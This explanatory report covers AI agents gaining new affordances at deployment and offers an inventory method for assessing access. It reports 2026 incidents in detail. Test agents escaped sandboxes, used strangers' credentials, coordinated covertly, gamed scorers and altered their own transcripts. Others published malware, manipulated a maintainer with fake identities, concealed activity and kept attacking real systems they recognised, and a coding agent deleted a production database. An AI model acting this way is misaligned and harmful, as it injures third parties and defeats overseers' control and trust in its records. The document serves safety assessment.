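# New affordances at deployment that did not exist during training

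## Affordances, training and deployment

An AI system is often trained in one setting and deployed in another, where its actions can affect more. One example is a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. It usually trains on throwaway copies of software repositories inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. If the agent deletes every file there, it fails the task and the training system opens a fresh sandbox. A company might later give the agent credentials for its production systems, the live servers and databases that customers use. A deletion command from the same agent could then destroy the company's records.

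Some engineers already grant this kind of access. *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now* (Gold, 2026) describes giving coding agents private keys for remote servers, tokens for AI services and a Gmail password. A password vault holds these secrets, and the agents generally use them without seeing their values. The vault makes an agent less likely to leak a key, but it does not by itself limit what the agent can do while the key works. Whoever approves such access has to judge how well an agent's behavior in the sandbox predicts its behavior with the credentials.

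### Affordances and three kinds of capability

Internet access, a credential and a robot arm are all affordances. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a proposal by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues from the auditing organisation Apollo Research, defines a system's available affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that it has. This broad definition includes the software around a model and the number of people the system deals with, since those people can act on its output.

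The same framework divides capability into three kinds, according to the affordances that each one assumes.

- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances at all. A trained chatbot in cold storage is absolutely capable of conversation, although it can hold none until someone loads it.
- Contextual capabilities are what the system could do now, with the affordances it has. A model that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing.
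- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position. Sharkey and colleagues' example is GPT-4, an OpenAI model that might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided. If it can browse the web, it can find a calculator, so the sum is within reach.

While the coding agent is in a sealed sandbox, deleting a production database is only an absolute capability. It becomes a contextual capability when the company gives the agent a working credential. If the credential is instead in a file that the agent could open but hasn't, the deletion is a reachable capability. An assessor who checks only the agent's official tool list will miss it.

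A system's capabilities don't determine what it will do. Sharkey and colleagues use "propensity" for the tendency to do one thing rather than another when both are possible. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was able to produce harmful content but had a propensity to refuse requests for it. It usually refused, yet users could extract the content with prompts written to get around the refusals. When a system gains a new affordance, developers may have no record of its propensity to use it, because the system has never had the chance to use it or decline to.

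In this framework, wider affordances increase a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but leave its absolute capabilities unchanged. In practice, a developer who adds a tool normally also adds instructions for using it. Sharkey and colleagues count a system's prompts as part of the system and accept that a different prompt can change its absolute capabilities. A release that adds both a database tool and a manual for it therefore changes both its affordances and the system itself, so test results for the earlier version set no firm upper limit on what the new one can do.

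Affordances also differ from permissions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), also from Apollo Research, treats permissions as a system's authorisations to use its affordances. A system might have technical access to a social media site to read posts but no permission to publish, or permission to publish but no access to the site. People often express permissions as written instructions, which don't remove the affordance. A system whose prompt forbids deletion can still delete data unless its credentials lack deletion rights.

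Researchers do not all use "affordances" in the same sense. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, uses the word only for an agent's components and design, and lists running code as a capability. Assessors who compare documents should check which sense each one uses.

### How an agent learns, and why developers restrict it

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the agent is in a state, which for a coding agent includes the task, the files and the results of its earlier commands. The agent may see only part of this state. It takes an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and the environment moves to a new state. A reward is a number that scores how well things went. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability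 of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. During the rollout, the current model works on a task in a sandbox and leaves a record of its steps. The training software then computes a reward from signals such as the share of tests the finished code passes. Finally, the learning algorithm updates the model's parameters, and the cycle repeats with the revised model. One production unit of the DSec platform serves about 3 million sandboxes a day.

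Rewards in this loop depend on what the agent did. An action that the sandbox made impossible earns neither reward nor penalty, so training can shape the agent's later use of it only indirectly, through habits learned from other actions.

One reason not to train with the real credentials and services is the expense of machine time, since small delays add up over many attempts. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) calculated that one extra second per attempt adds 278 hours of machine time over a million attempts. An extra tenth of a second per action, with 150 actions in each attempt, adds 4,167 hours. The gap between the fastest and slowest kinds of environment they measured was 5,316 hours. They work for Daytona, a sandbox vendor, and their timings depend on particular hardware and settings, but the multiplication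 holds for any developer.

Outside services cause further problems at this scale. *SynthTools* (2025) lists access keys, usage quotas, rate limits, and interfaces that change or disappear. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) calls real interfaces expensive and unstable, and uses a language model to simulate the tools. An agent trained this way practises writing requests and sees plausible replies, but its requests have no effect on any real account.

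Safety is another reason. Huang and colleagues treat whatever an agent runs as untrusted, so their platform separates the sandboxes from the trusted training servers and sets network rules for each task. In one sample configuration, the agent can download Python packages but cannot reach the JavaScript package registry. Some restrictions also protect the reward. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, hides a repository's history while the agent works and puts the network controls in a process that the agent cannot modify. Otherwise an agent might look up an existing solution and be rewarded as if it had written one itself.

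Developers also need repeatability. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the same task many times, and the learning algorithm has to work out which choices led to better scores. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) points out that simulated tools may give different answers to the same request in the same state. It proposes storing past requests and replies and consulting similar ones before generating a new reply. Resetting or discarding the environment after each attempt also helps because, as Graviet and colleagues explain, leftovers from one attempt could contaminate the next.

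A developer can make sandboxes more realistic, but for these reasons it can't give an agent live production credentials in each of several million attempts. Some gap between what an agent can do during and after training is therefore normal.

### Unfamiliar inputs, granted actions and found actions

Surprises after training can arise in at least three different situations, which need different evidence, but people often describe them all as the system encountering something new.

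An agent's inputs may be unfamiliar at deployment while its available actions stay the same, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. For example, an agent trained mostly on modern web applications might be given a forty-year-old accounting program. It still reads files, edits them and runs tests. It may perform badly, but the developer can study the problem by adding more old programs to the same sandbox.

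A granted affordance is a new action that somebody has decided the system should have. Gold's keys are one example, and a mail account that a company connects to its assistant is another. A grant has a date and a responsible person, so someone can review it beforehand, but people can still misjudge how much access they are giving. Railway, a company that hosts software and databases for other firms, offers access tokens that cover an entire account, one workspace or a single project. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of an accident in April 2026, Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

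That accident involved a found affordance, an action that the system made available to itself without anyone deciding that it should. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a private area for testing code, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It searched unrelated files, found a Railway token and used it to delete the company's production database. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that nobody had asked for a deletion and that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

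The description of the agent's search comes from PocketOS's founder. Railway confirms the token and the command. Abdelwahab adds that the token carried account-wide access, the broadest level available, and that Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, whereas the dashboard allowed 48 hours to change one's mind. The founder also reported that the backups were lost, but Abdelwahab says the deletion had made them look unavailable and Railway later recovered the data.

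PocketOS had given the agent a staging task and access to local files. Those files already made the production database one of the agent's reachable capabilities, and it became a contextual one when the agent read the token. The agent's list of tools did not change. When an agent works through a command line, a new affordance is often a command it could already type but that only now succeeds. The agent could have typed the same request in a training sandbox, but it would have failed there without a valid token and a route to Railway.

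Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* similarly distinguishes between affordances that developers give a system intentionally and those they give it unintentionally. It assigns the first kind to audits of deployment plans and the second to audits of security. An affordance that a system persuades people to grant doesn't fit neatly into either category. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a highly capable system whose only outlet is a terminal, through which it persuades its testers to give it internet access. The testers decide to grant the access, but the system has influenced their reasons. *The Loss of Control Playbook* accordingly advises decision-makers to account for the possibility of such manipulation when they consider any request for more access.

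### Why the boundary between training and deployment is imperfect

"Training" and "deployment" each imply several properties. In the usual picture, during training the model's parameters change, mistakes do little harm, the system runs in a sandbox and the developer picks the inputs. After deployment, the parameters stay fixed, mistakes do more harm and the inputs come from outside. These properties don't always occur together. A company may keep updating a model that customers already use, and a robot can break an expensive arm while it is still learning.

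Sharkey and colleagues hold that the distinction between training and deployment matters to risk only because it imperfectly reflects which affordances a system has. They contrast offline training, in which a system learns from a fixed dataset and its outputs affect almost nothing, with online training, in which the data come from the system's own actions. Online training therefore usually requires an environment in which the system can act, and when that environment is the real world, training resembles deployment. Reinforcement learning in a sandbox is also online training, but its safety depends on how well the sandbox isolates the system from the real world.

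Sandboxes do not always contain agents, which can find new affordances and damage real infrastructure before release. Huang and colleagues report that agents in their sandboxes scanned for reachable network services and used package-download services to fetch existing implementations of the code they were supposed to write. One agent tried to get around the file controls with a low-level operation that swaps the contents of two files, which corrupted the filesystem and forced it to shut down. Tests carry the same risk. OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 its models broke out of an isolated internal evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

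For decisions about access, deployment is best understood as any use in which a system's actions have real effects. That includes public release, internal use by the developer, and any test or training run from which the system can reach a live service. Apollo Research similarly lists public release, internal use and internet access as changes that call for a risk assessment.

The older distinction between training and deployment remains important for what the model learns. While the parameters are still changing, an unintended action that raises the reward becomes more likely in later attempts, so the model can learn to exploit a single gap in the sandbox habitually. Once the parameters are fixed, the same success has no lasting effect on the model. But the stage of development is a poor guide to which actions are available at a given moment. DeepSeek's platform, for example, can change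 a sandbox's network rules between phases of a task, so an agent's affordances can widen in the middle of a training run.

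## The 2026 tests in which models acted on the live internet

In July 2026 the developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each discovered that agents in their tests had acted against real people or companies on the internet. All three had been running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computer systems. In a typical exercise, known as capture the flag, the agent has to retrieve secret data from a target machine to prove it got in. The testers had turned off the cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking work in public products, to measure the most each model could do.

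OpenAI intended its test to be sealed off from the internet, but its agents found a way out. Anthropic also intended its tests to be sealed, but a configuration mistake left the internet connected. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit one specified software vulnerability. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them get packages from Artifactory, an internal package store, instead of from public websites.

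This arrangement had two weaknesses. The sandboxes shared one copy of Artifactory, where an agent could see traces of what other agents had done. Artifactory could also fetch material from outside, and it contained vulnerabilities that nobody had yet discovered. The agents therefore had a possible route to the internet from the start, although OpenAI had not given them a tool for reaching it.

Agents reached the internet through Artifactory on 8 July. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. By 13 July agents had run their own code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half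 days, according to The Decoder. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a day after an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside Artifactory, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release.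 The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

### What OpenAI's training runs had already shown

Much of this behavior had appeared in training two months earlier. On 8 May an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to get online through Artifactory. The attempt failed but left a file behind.

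On 12 May an agent that lacked a protein database file wrote a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the notes.

Agents had also targeted Hugging Face in May. On 13 May, an agent whose training run did include controlled web access used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for the missing protein file. On 26 May, other agents found six more credentials and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion, but in May, as in July, agents that lacked something for their task found and used strangers' credentials.

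OpenAI staff saw parts of this as it happened. Around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. An alert the next day led responders to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Heavy agent traffic then caused an Artifactory outage on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the vulnerable routes it had identified and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

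Training had also rewarded related behavior. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a gap in the set-up, copied the hidden library and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a test social media site, although the interface offered no way to set the time. It explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the timestamp. OpenAI says the model also earned a reward in cases like this.

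After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning from training. It found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure had increased during one run that contributed to the research model. The published trend covers only part of that run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

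OpenAI had trained this model during the weeks when both the message board and the route to the internet through the package store were available, so that internet access was not a new affordance in July. The model had practised getting around its sandbox, and training had strengthened the habit. Almost all the evidence for this comes from OpenAI, because METR's review did not cover the training runs, though several researchers told METR that the models had tended to build improvised message boards since at least May.

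Agents had many opportunities to fall into these habits on ExploitGym. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. METR reports that the benchmark's creators estimate that agents cannot solve 30% to 40% of the tasks in the intended way. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the unsolved 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Difficulty may not fully explain this, because agents stuck on a hard task probably also work for longer, and OpenAI found that participation in the message board rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed.

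### Where METR's account differs from OpenAI's

OpenAI explains the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of starting the main message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail an agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way.

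The evidence for this is an automated classification of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It labelled about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. Most agents showed an interest in both, and METR did not check the labels in detail, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts. If so, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had generated, and they spent much of the attack trying to get past a check that did not exist.

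The accounts conflict more directly over the agents' records. OpenAI says that it saw agents try to falsify tool records, but that none of these attempts affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had altered the record of their own actions. In one, a command appeared to return text that it had never produced. The two organisations may mean different logs, but OpenAI supplied the transcripts that METR examined. All the alterations METR found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no agent succeed in rewriting earlier parts of its record. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people, but anyone who judges an agent by its transcripts relies on the same record.

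METR also found that many agents recognised the limits of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. A few held back in part. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, the manipulation of people to gain access. METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

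METR's review has limits. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions in advance, and could redact non-public information. There was also so much text that the reviewers had to delegate much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR warns that these agents made errors and may have described the behavior too charitably.

### Anthropic's four incidents

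OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the results of that search, which covered 141,006 evaluation runs. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. The four incidents comprise seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

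All seven took place in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside partner. The prompts stated that the agent had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected, so the models did not have to get past any barrier to go online. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope or limited where the agent could look for the flag.

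- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January, after failing to abort its task. Anthropic had not yet studied this run in depth when it published its fuller assessment in September.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four separate runs. The fictional target shared its name with a real web domain, and the model turned to the real company when it had trouble reaching the simulated one. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop on that account.
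- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry from which most programmers install Python packages.
- An internal research model could not reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it noticed that the application belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise.

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 case the most worrying. The model expected the fictional company's machines to install its package. To publish it on PyPI, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried and failed to find cryptocurrency to pay for one, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that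 Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database.

Early in the run the model had considered that it might be on the real internet. In that case, it wrote, publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then concluded that the environment was staged, because it did not recognise the security certificates on its connections, which were genuine, and because the system clocks gave the year as 2026. When security scanners began to install the package, it treated them as part of the exercise.

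In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompts had given the models false information. It revised that view in September and now sees two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively, in a way that justifies continuing with the task. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep going even when this could cause harm.

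Anthropic showed the tool results from the incident one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that conclusion in only three cases, about 1%. Anthropic also became less encouraged by the research model's decision to stop, because that model kept attacking in most reruns from points in its transcript.

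Anthropic found some biased reasoning in its training transcripts, but not the kind of build-up that OpenAI found. The rate did not rise over training, and the company could not identify a single root cause. It did have milder warnings from two earlier models. Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to search for user credentials, and Claude Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a business test after describing the practice as unethical. But Anthropic had never tested its models on a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

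The January run was a warning that went unnoticed for about seven months. The other six runs took place in April or later. If someone had examined the January transcript promptly, they might have discovered before then that Irregular's exercises could reach the internet. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

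### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's agents had exactly the access that the testers intended. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave them internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. The sandbox separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out of it. However, AISI had not told the agents to restrict their use of the internet or to avoid social engineering, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

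AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Most of this activity came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent between 25 and 28 July. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

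The agent left public notes offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, although it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour.

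As a rough comparison, both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions occurred in a single run, so the other nine affected runs in AISI's totals were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for these percentages would be about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and under 1% to about 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The true uncertainty is larger because some agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind, which could have influenced their behavior. The figures suggest that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behavior in AISI's test, but the rates can't be applied to other settings.

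AISI attributes part of the problem to its earlier decision to accept the risk of open internet access, which it made for less capable models and did not revisit quickly enough. It had also seen no clear need to instruct models against such behavior if their developers had given them alignment training. There was already some evidence that such instructions were needed. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident four days before the AISI activity began. Anthropic had identified its own Mythos 5 incident one day before the activity began, but it did not publish its findings until 30 July, after AISI had stopped its runs. When AISI published its account, it was still working out the scope of an independent review with METR.

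### Access obtained, left open and granted

Anthropic's mistake was the easiest of the three to catch, because one attempt to contact an outside address from inside the exercise would have exposed it. The company says that carefully validating all internet paths would have helped. The same check would have misled OpenAI, because its sandboxes did block direct connections. OpenAI needed to examine what an agent could do through Artifactory, or to act on what agents had been doing with it since May. AISI knew what access it had granted but had set no limit on its use, so an agent could use the same connection to download a tool or to write to a stranger.

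Mythos 5 took part in both the Anthropic and the AISI tests. Anthropic's first explanation relied heavily on the false statement that the model had no internet access. AISI deliberately gave the same model internet access, and it still acted outside the scope of the test in about a fifth of its runs, so a false statement about access is not necessary for this behavior. The model may still have believed its surroundings were fictional, since AISI cannot yet say when the model understood that its actions were real.

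The AISI case also shows that behavior missing from one set of incidents can appear in another. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no coordination between agents in its four incidents, but at AISI, Mythos 5 disguised its earlier activity and left instructions for other agents.

Investigators did not find agents pursuing a goal unrelated to the test in any of the three cases. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) makes this point about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and AISI says that its agents acted to complete the task. This offers limited reassurance to someone deciding whether to widen an agent's access, because an agent that is only trying to complete its task can still use a stranger's credentials to do so.

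### How much the test conditions explain

All three organisations point out that the public does not use the models under these conditions. The most obvious difference is that safeguards were missing from the tests. Anthropic later tested the cyber classifiers on one of its public models and found that they would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. Both results are retrospective and come from the companies. Classifiers that look for cyberattacks are also less relevant to an agent doing ordinary work, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

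The tests also instructed the models to attack something, which an ordinary customer would not do. That may have made further attacks seem like part of the task, especially in Anthropic's exercises. Such an instruction does not explain the May events at OpenAI, which began with a spreadsheet and some links that the agent could not open.

Hard or impossible tasks played a part in all three cases. At OpenAI, the unsolved tasks dominated the message board. Two of Anthropic's models turned to real companies when they could not reach their fictional targets. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. But the agent also went beyond that scope in runs where it had the instructions it needed to succeed as intended. Deployed agents meet impossible tasks too, for example when a file is missing or a password has expired.

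Missing instructions excuse some of these models more than others. Neither Anthropic nor AISI had told its agents which uses of the internet were off limits, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept its models offline. OpenAI's prompts, however, told each agent to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and put great effort into getting around it.

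## Listing what the deployed system can do that it could not do in training

A written list of the actions an agent can take gives the person approving its access something specific to check, though it would not have prevented every accident of 2026.

An assessor can describe the whole system, list what it can affect in training and in deployment, subtract the training list from the deployment list, and then work out what else the system could obtain from there.

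### Describing the whole system

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, represents a configured system as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, and H is the harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools, memory and permissions. E is the environment in which the system acts, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it.

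A change to any one of these can make a new action possible, even if the other three stay the same. A new tool changes the harness. If a company points the same tool at a production server instead of a test server, only the environment changes. A better model may succeed with a tool that the previous model could not use. A new customer may have authority over accounts that the previous customer did not control.

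The harness is easy to overlook because much of it looks like routine infrastructure. Zhu and Cai count retries, spending limits, approval steps and recovery procedures as part of the harness. Raising the number of retries from 3 to 1,000 adds no tool, but it could make guessing a password practical.

Zhu and Cai keep the people the system affects separate from U, because those people may not have delegated anything. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's test. An inventory therefore needs one column for affected people and another for whoever approved the access.

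### Taking the difference

Each entry should name an effect and its target, such as "delete rows in the customer database". If the assessor lists only tools, "run a command" appears under both training and deployment, so comparing the lists doesn't reveal that the same command reaches different machines in deployment. When the entries are effects, the new actions are those on the deployment list that are missing from the training list.

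The assessor should also list protections that existed only in training, such as the replacement of a damaged sandbox with a fresh one.

Nine kinds of resource cover most of what an agent might gain:

- **Tools.** The entry should include anything the agent can do by writing and running its own scripts.
- **Credentials.** What matters is everything the key permits, which may be far more than the task for which someone created it.
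- **Network reach.** This includes indirect routes, such as the shared package service in OpenAI's case.
- **Money.** Cloud budgets and free trials count as well as payment cards.
- **Memory.** Zhu and Cai distinguish the current conversation from memories of past tasks, resumable task records, learned skills and lasting authority. An agent that starts each conversation afresh may still have last month's credential.
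- **Running time.** The assessor should record how long the agent can run, whether it can schedule itself and how many copies can run at once.
- **Other agents.** Each may have access that the first agent lacks and may use it on request.
- **People.** The list should cover everyone the agent can contact, inside and outside the organisation.
- **Physical devices.** In August 2026 Anthropic previewed a standard software layer through which agents could discover and operate programmable devices, according to Zhu and Cai. An agent with such a layer may find equipment that nobody meant to connect.

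### Working out what it could obtain

The difference so far contains only contextual capabilities, the things the agent could do now. To find its reachable capabilities, the assessor starts with the affordances it has, R<sub>0</sub>, and adds everything it could obtain by using them, which gives R<sub>1</sub>. The assessor then adds whatever R<sub>1</sub> makes obtainable, and repeats this step until a round adds nothing new.

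For PocketOS, R<sub>0</sub> included a command line, local files and a network connection. The first round would have added the Railway token in one of those files. The second would have added everything the token allowed, including deletion of the production database.

An agent may be able to guess credentials as well as find them in files. In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the model found information online and guessed credentials that it believed were within the scope of the test. Any account with a weak password therefore belongs on the list if the agent can reach its login page.

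What the deployed system can do also depends on the model's ability. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a system with high absolute capabilities can have dangerously large reachable capabilities even with few affordances. A company that installs a stronger model should repeat this step even if it changes no tools or permissions.

### Why combinations matter

Twelve tools make 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2) and 220 groups of three. A thirteenth tool adds only one line to the inventory but 12 pairs.

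A tool that only reads private documents can do little harm alone, and the same is true of a tool that only sends messages to outsiders, but an agent with both can leak the documents. It might paste a customer's details into a public bug report by mistake, or it might obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a web page, which is an attack called indirect prompt injection.

The assessor can narrow the search by marking which tools read private data and which send data out. If five of the twelve tools read private data and three others send data out, the assessor has 15 pairs to check for leaks. The same method works for other dangers, such as combining a tool that reads strangers' text with one that makes irreversible changes.

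This shortcut misses longer chains. One agent could copy a document into a shared folder, and another agent could then send it from there. When agents can exchange files or messages, the assessor should pool their tools and count the combinations for the whole group.

Assessments of dangerous capabilities have a similar gap. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) notes that developers' thresholds usually concern one capability at a time, and that researchers have not agreed on how to account for several together.

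### Removing an affordance or narrowing its permissions

The Playbook also offers a way to decide which entries to allow. It concerns disasters on a national scale or larger, and would class the deletion of one company's database as a lesser "deviation", but its questions still work for smaller decisions. Stix and colleagues focus on three conditions outside the model because experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, and at what level.

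**Deployment context** is what a system is used for and the setting it is used in. A system that transcribes old documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps choose the army's targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably be severe and could spread because of complexity or lack of time. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research itself. They would rule out some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards.

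The decision-maker next asks whether the task requires each affordance, then considers every action it could enable and the harm each action could do. This is feasible for a tool with three fixed commands. Nobody can list every action available through a command line or a web browser, so for those the decision-maker lists the kinds of target the system could reach.

**Permissions** limit how the system may use the affordances that remain. Stix and colleagues apply the security principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the permissions its task requires. They also advise weighing the loss of oversight, since a system permitted to run any code can act without its overseer knowing.

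Removing an affordance takes more actions off the inventory than narrowing its permissions does. If a company withdraws an agent's database credential, the agent loses every action that depended on that credential. If the company replaces it with a read-only one, the agent can no longer use the credential to delete records but can still read them all.

A limit on access also depends on the component that enforces it. OpenAI's package service was in effect a narrow form of internet access, and agents widened it by exploiting its flaws. Removing a tool can also fail if the agent has another way to do the same thing. For example, removing a database tool achieves little when the agent can run commands and the database password is in a configuration file. After each restriction, the assessor needs to work out again what the agent could obtain.

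Stix and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions make a system less useful, and they expect economic and strategic pressure for broader access to grow.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a coding agent in a sandbox and then connects it to its live systems. Its inventory might look like this.

| Resource | In training | In deployment | Can the company undo the effects? | Who is affected |
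|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Edits a throwaway copy | Adds code to the company's repository | Usually, from the version history | Developers, and customers after a release |
| Database credential | None | Reads, changes and deletes live records | Only from backups that the agent cannot delete | Customers and staff |
| Network | Downloads approved packages | Contacts any public website | No, once a request has arrived | Owners of those sites |
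| Cloud budget | None | Rents servers for up to $2,000 a month | It can stop the servers but not recover the money | The company |
| Memory | Wiped after each task | Keeps notes between tasks | It can delete the notes but not undo actions based on them | Later users of the agent |
| Running time | Stops after 150 actions | Runs overnight without supervision | It can stop the agent, but earlier effects remain | Staff on call |
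| Other agents | None | Gives work to an agent that releases software | Depends on what that agent did | The release team and customers |
| Email | Writes to a simulated user | Writes to staff and customers | No, although it can send a correction | Recipients |

The database, network and email rows deserve attention first because they can have lasting effects and affect people outside the company. The cloud budget could expand the access listed in the other rows, although it looks minor by comparison. Stix and colleagues warn that a system able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials could give itself more resources or privileges.

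Capabilities in different rows can also combine. If the company gives the coding agent a read-only database credential instead, the agent can still read customer records and email them to someone. It may also still be able to delete them by writing code that includes database changes, because the release agent might run any such changes automatically.

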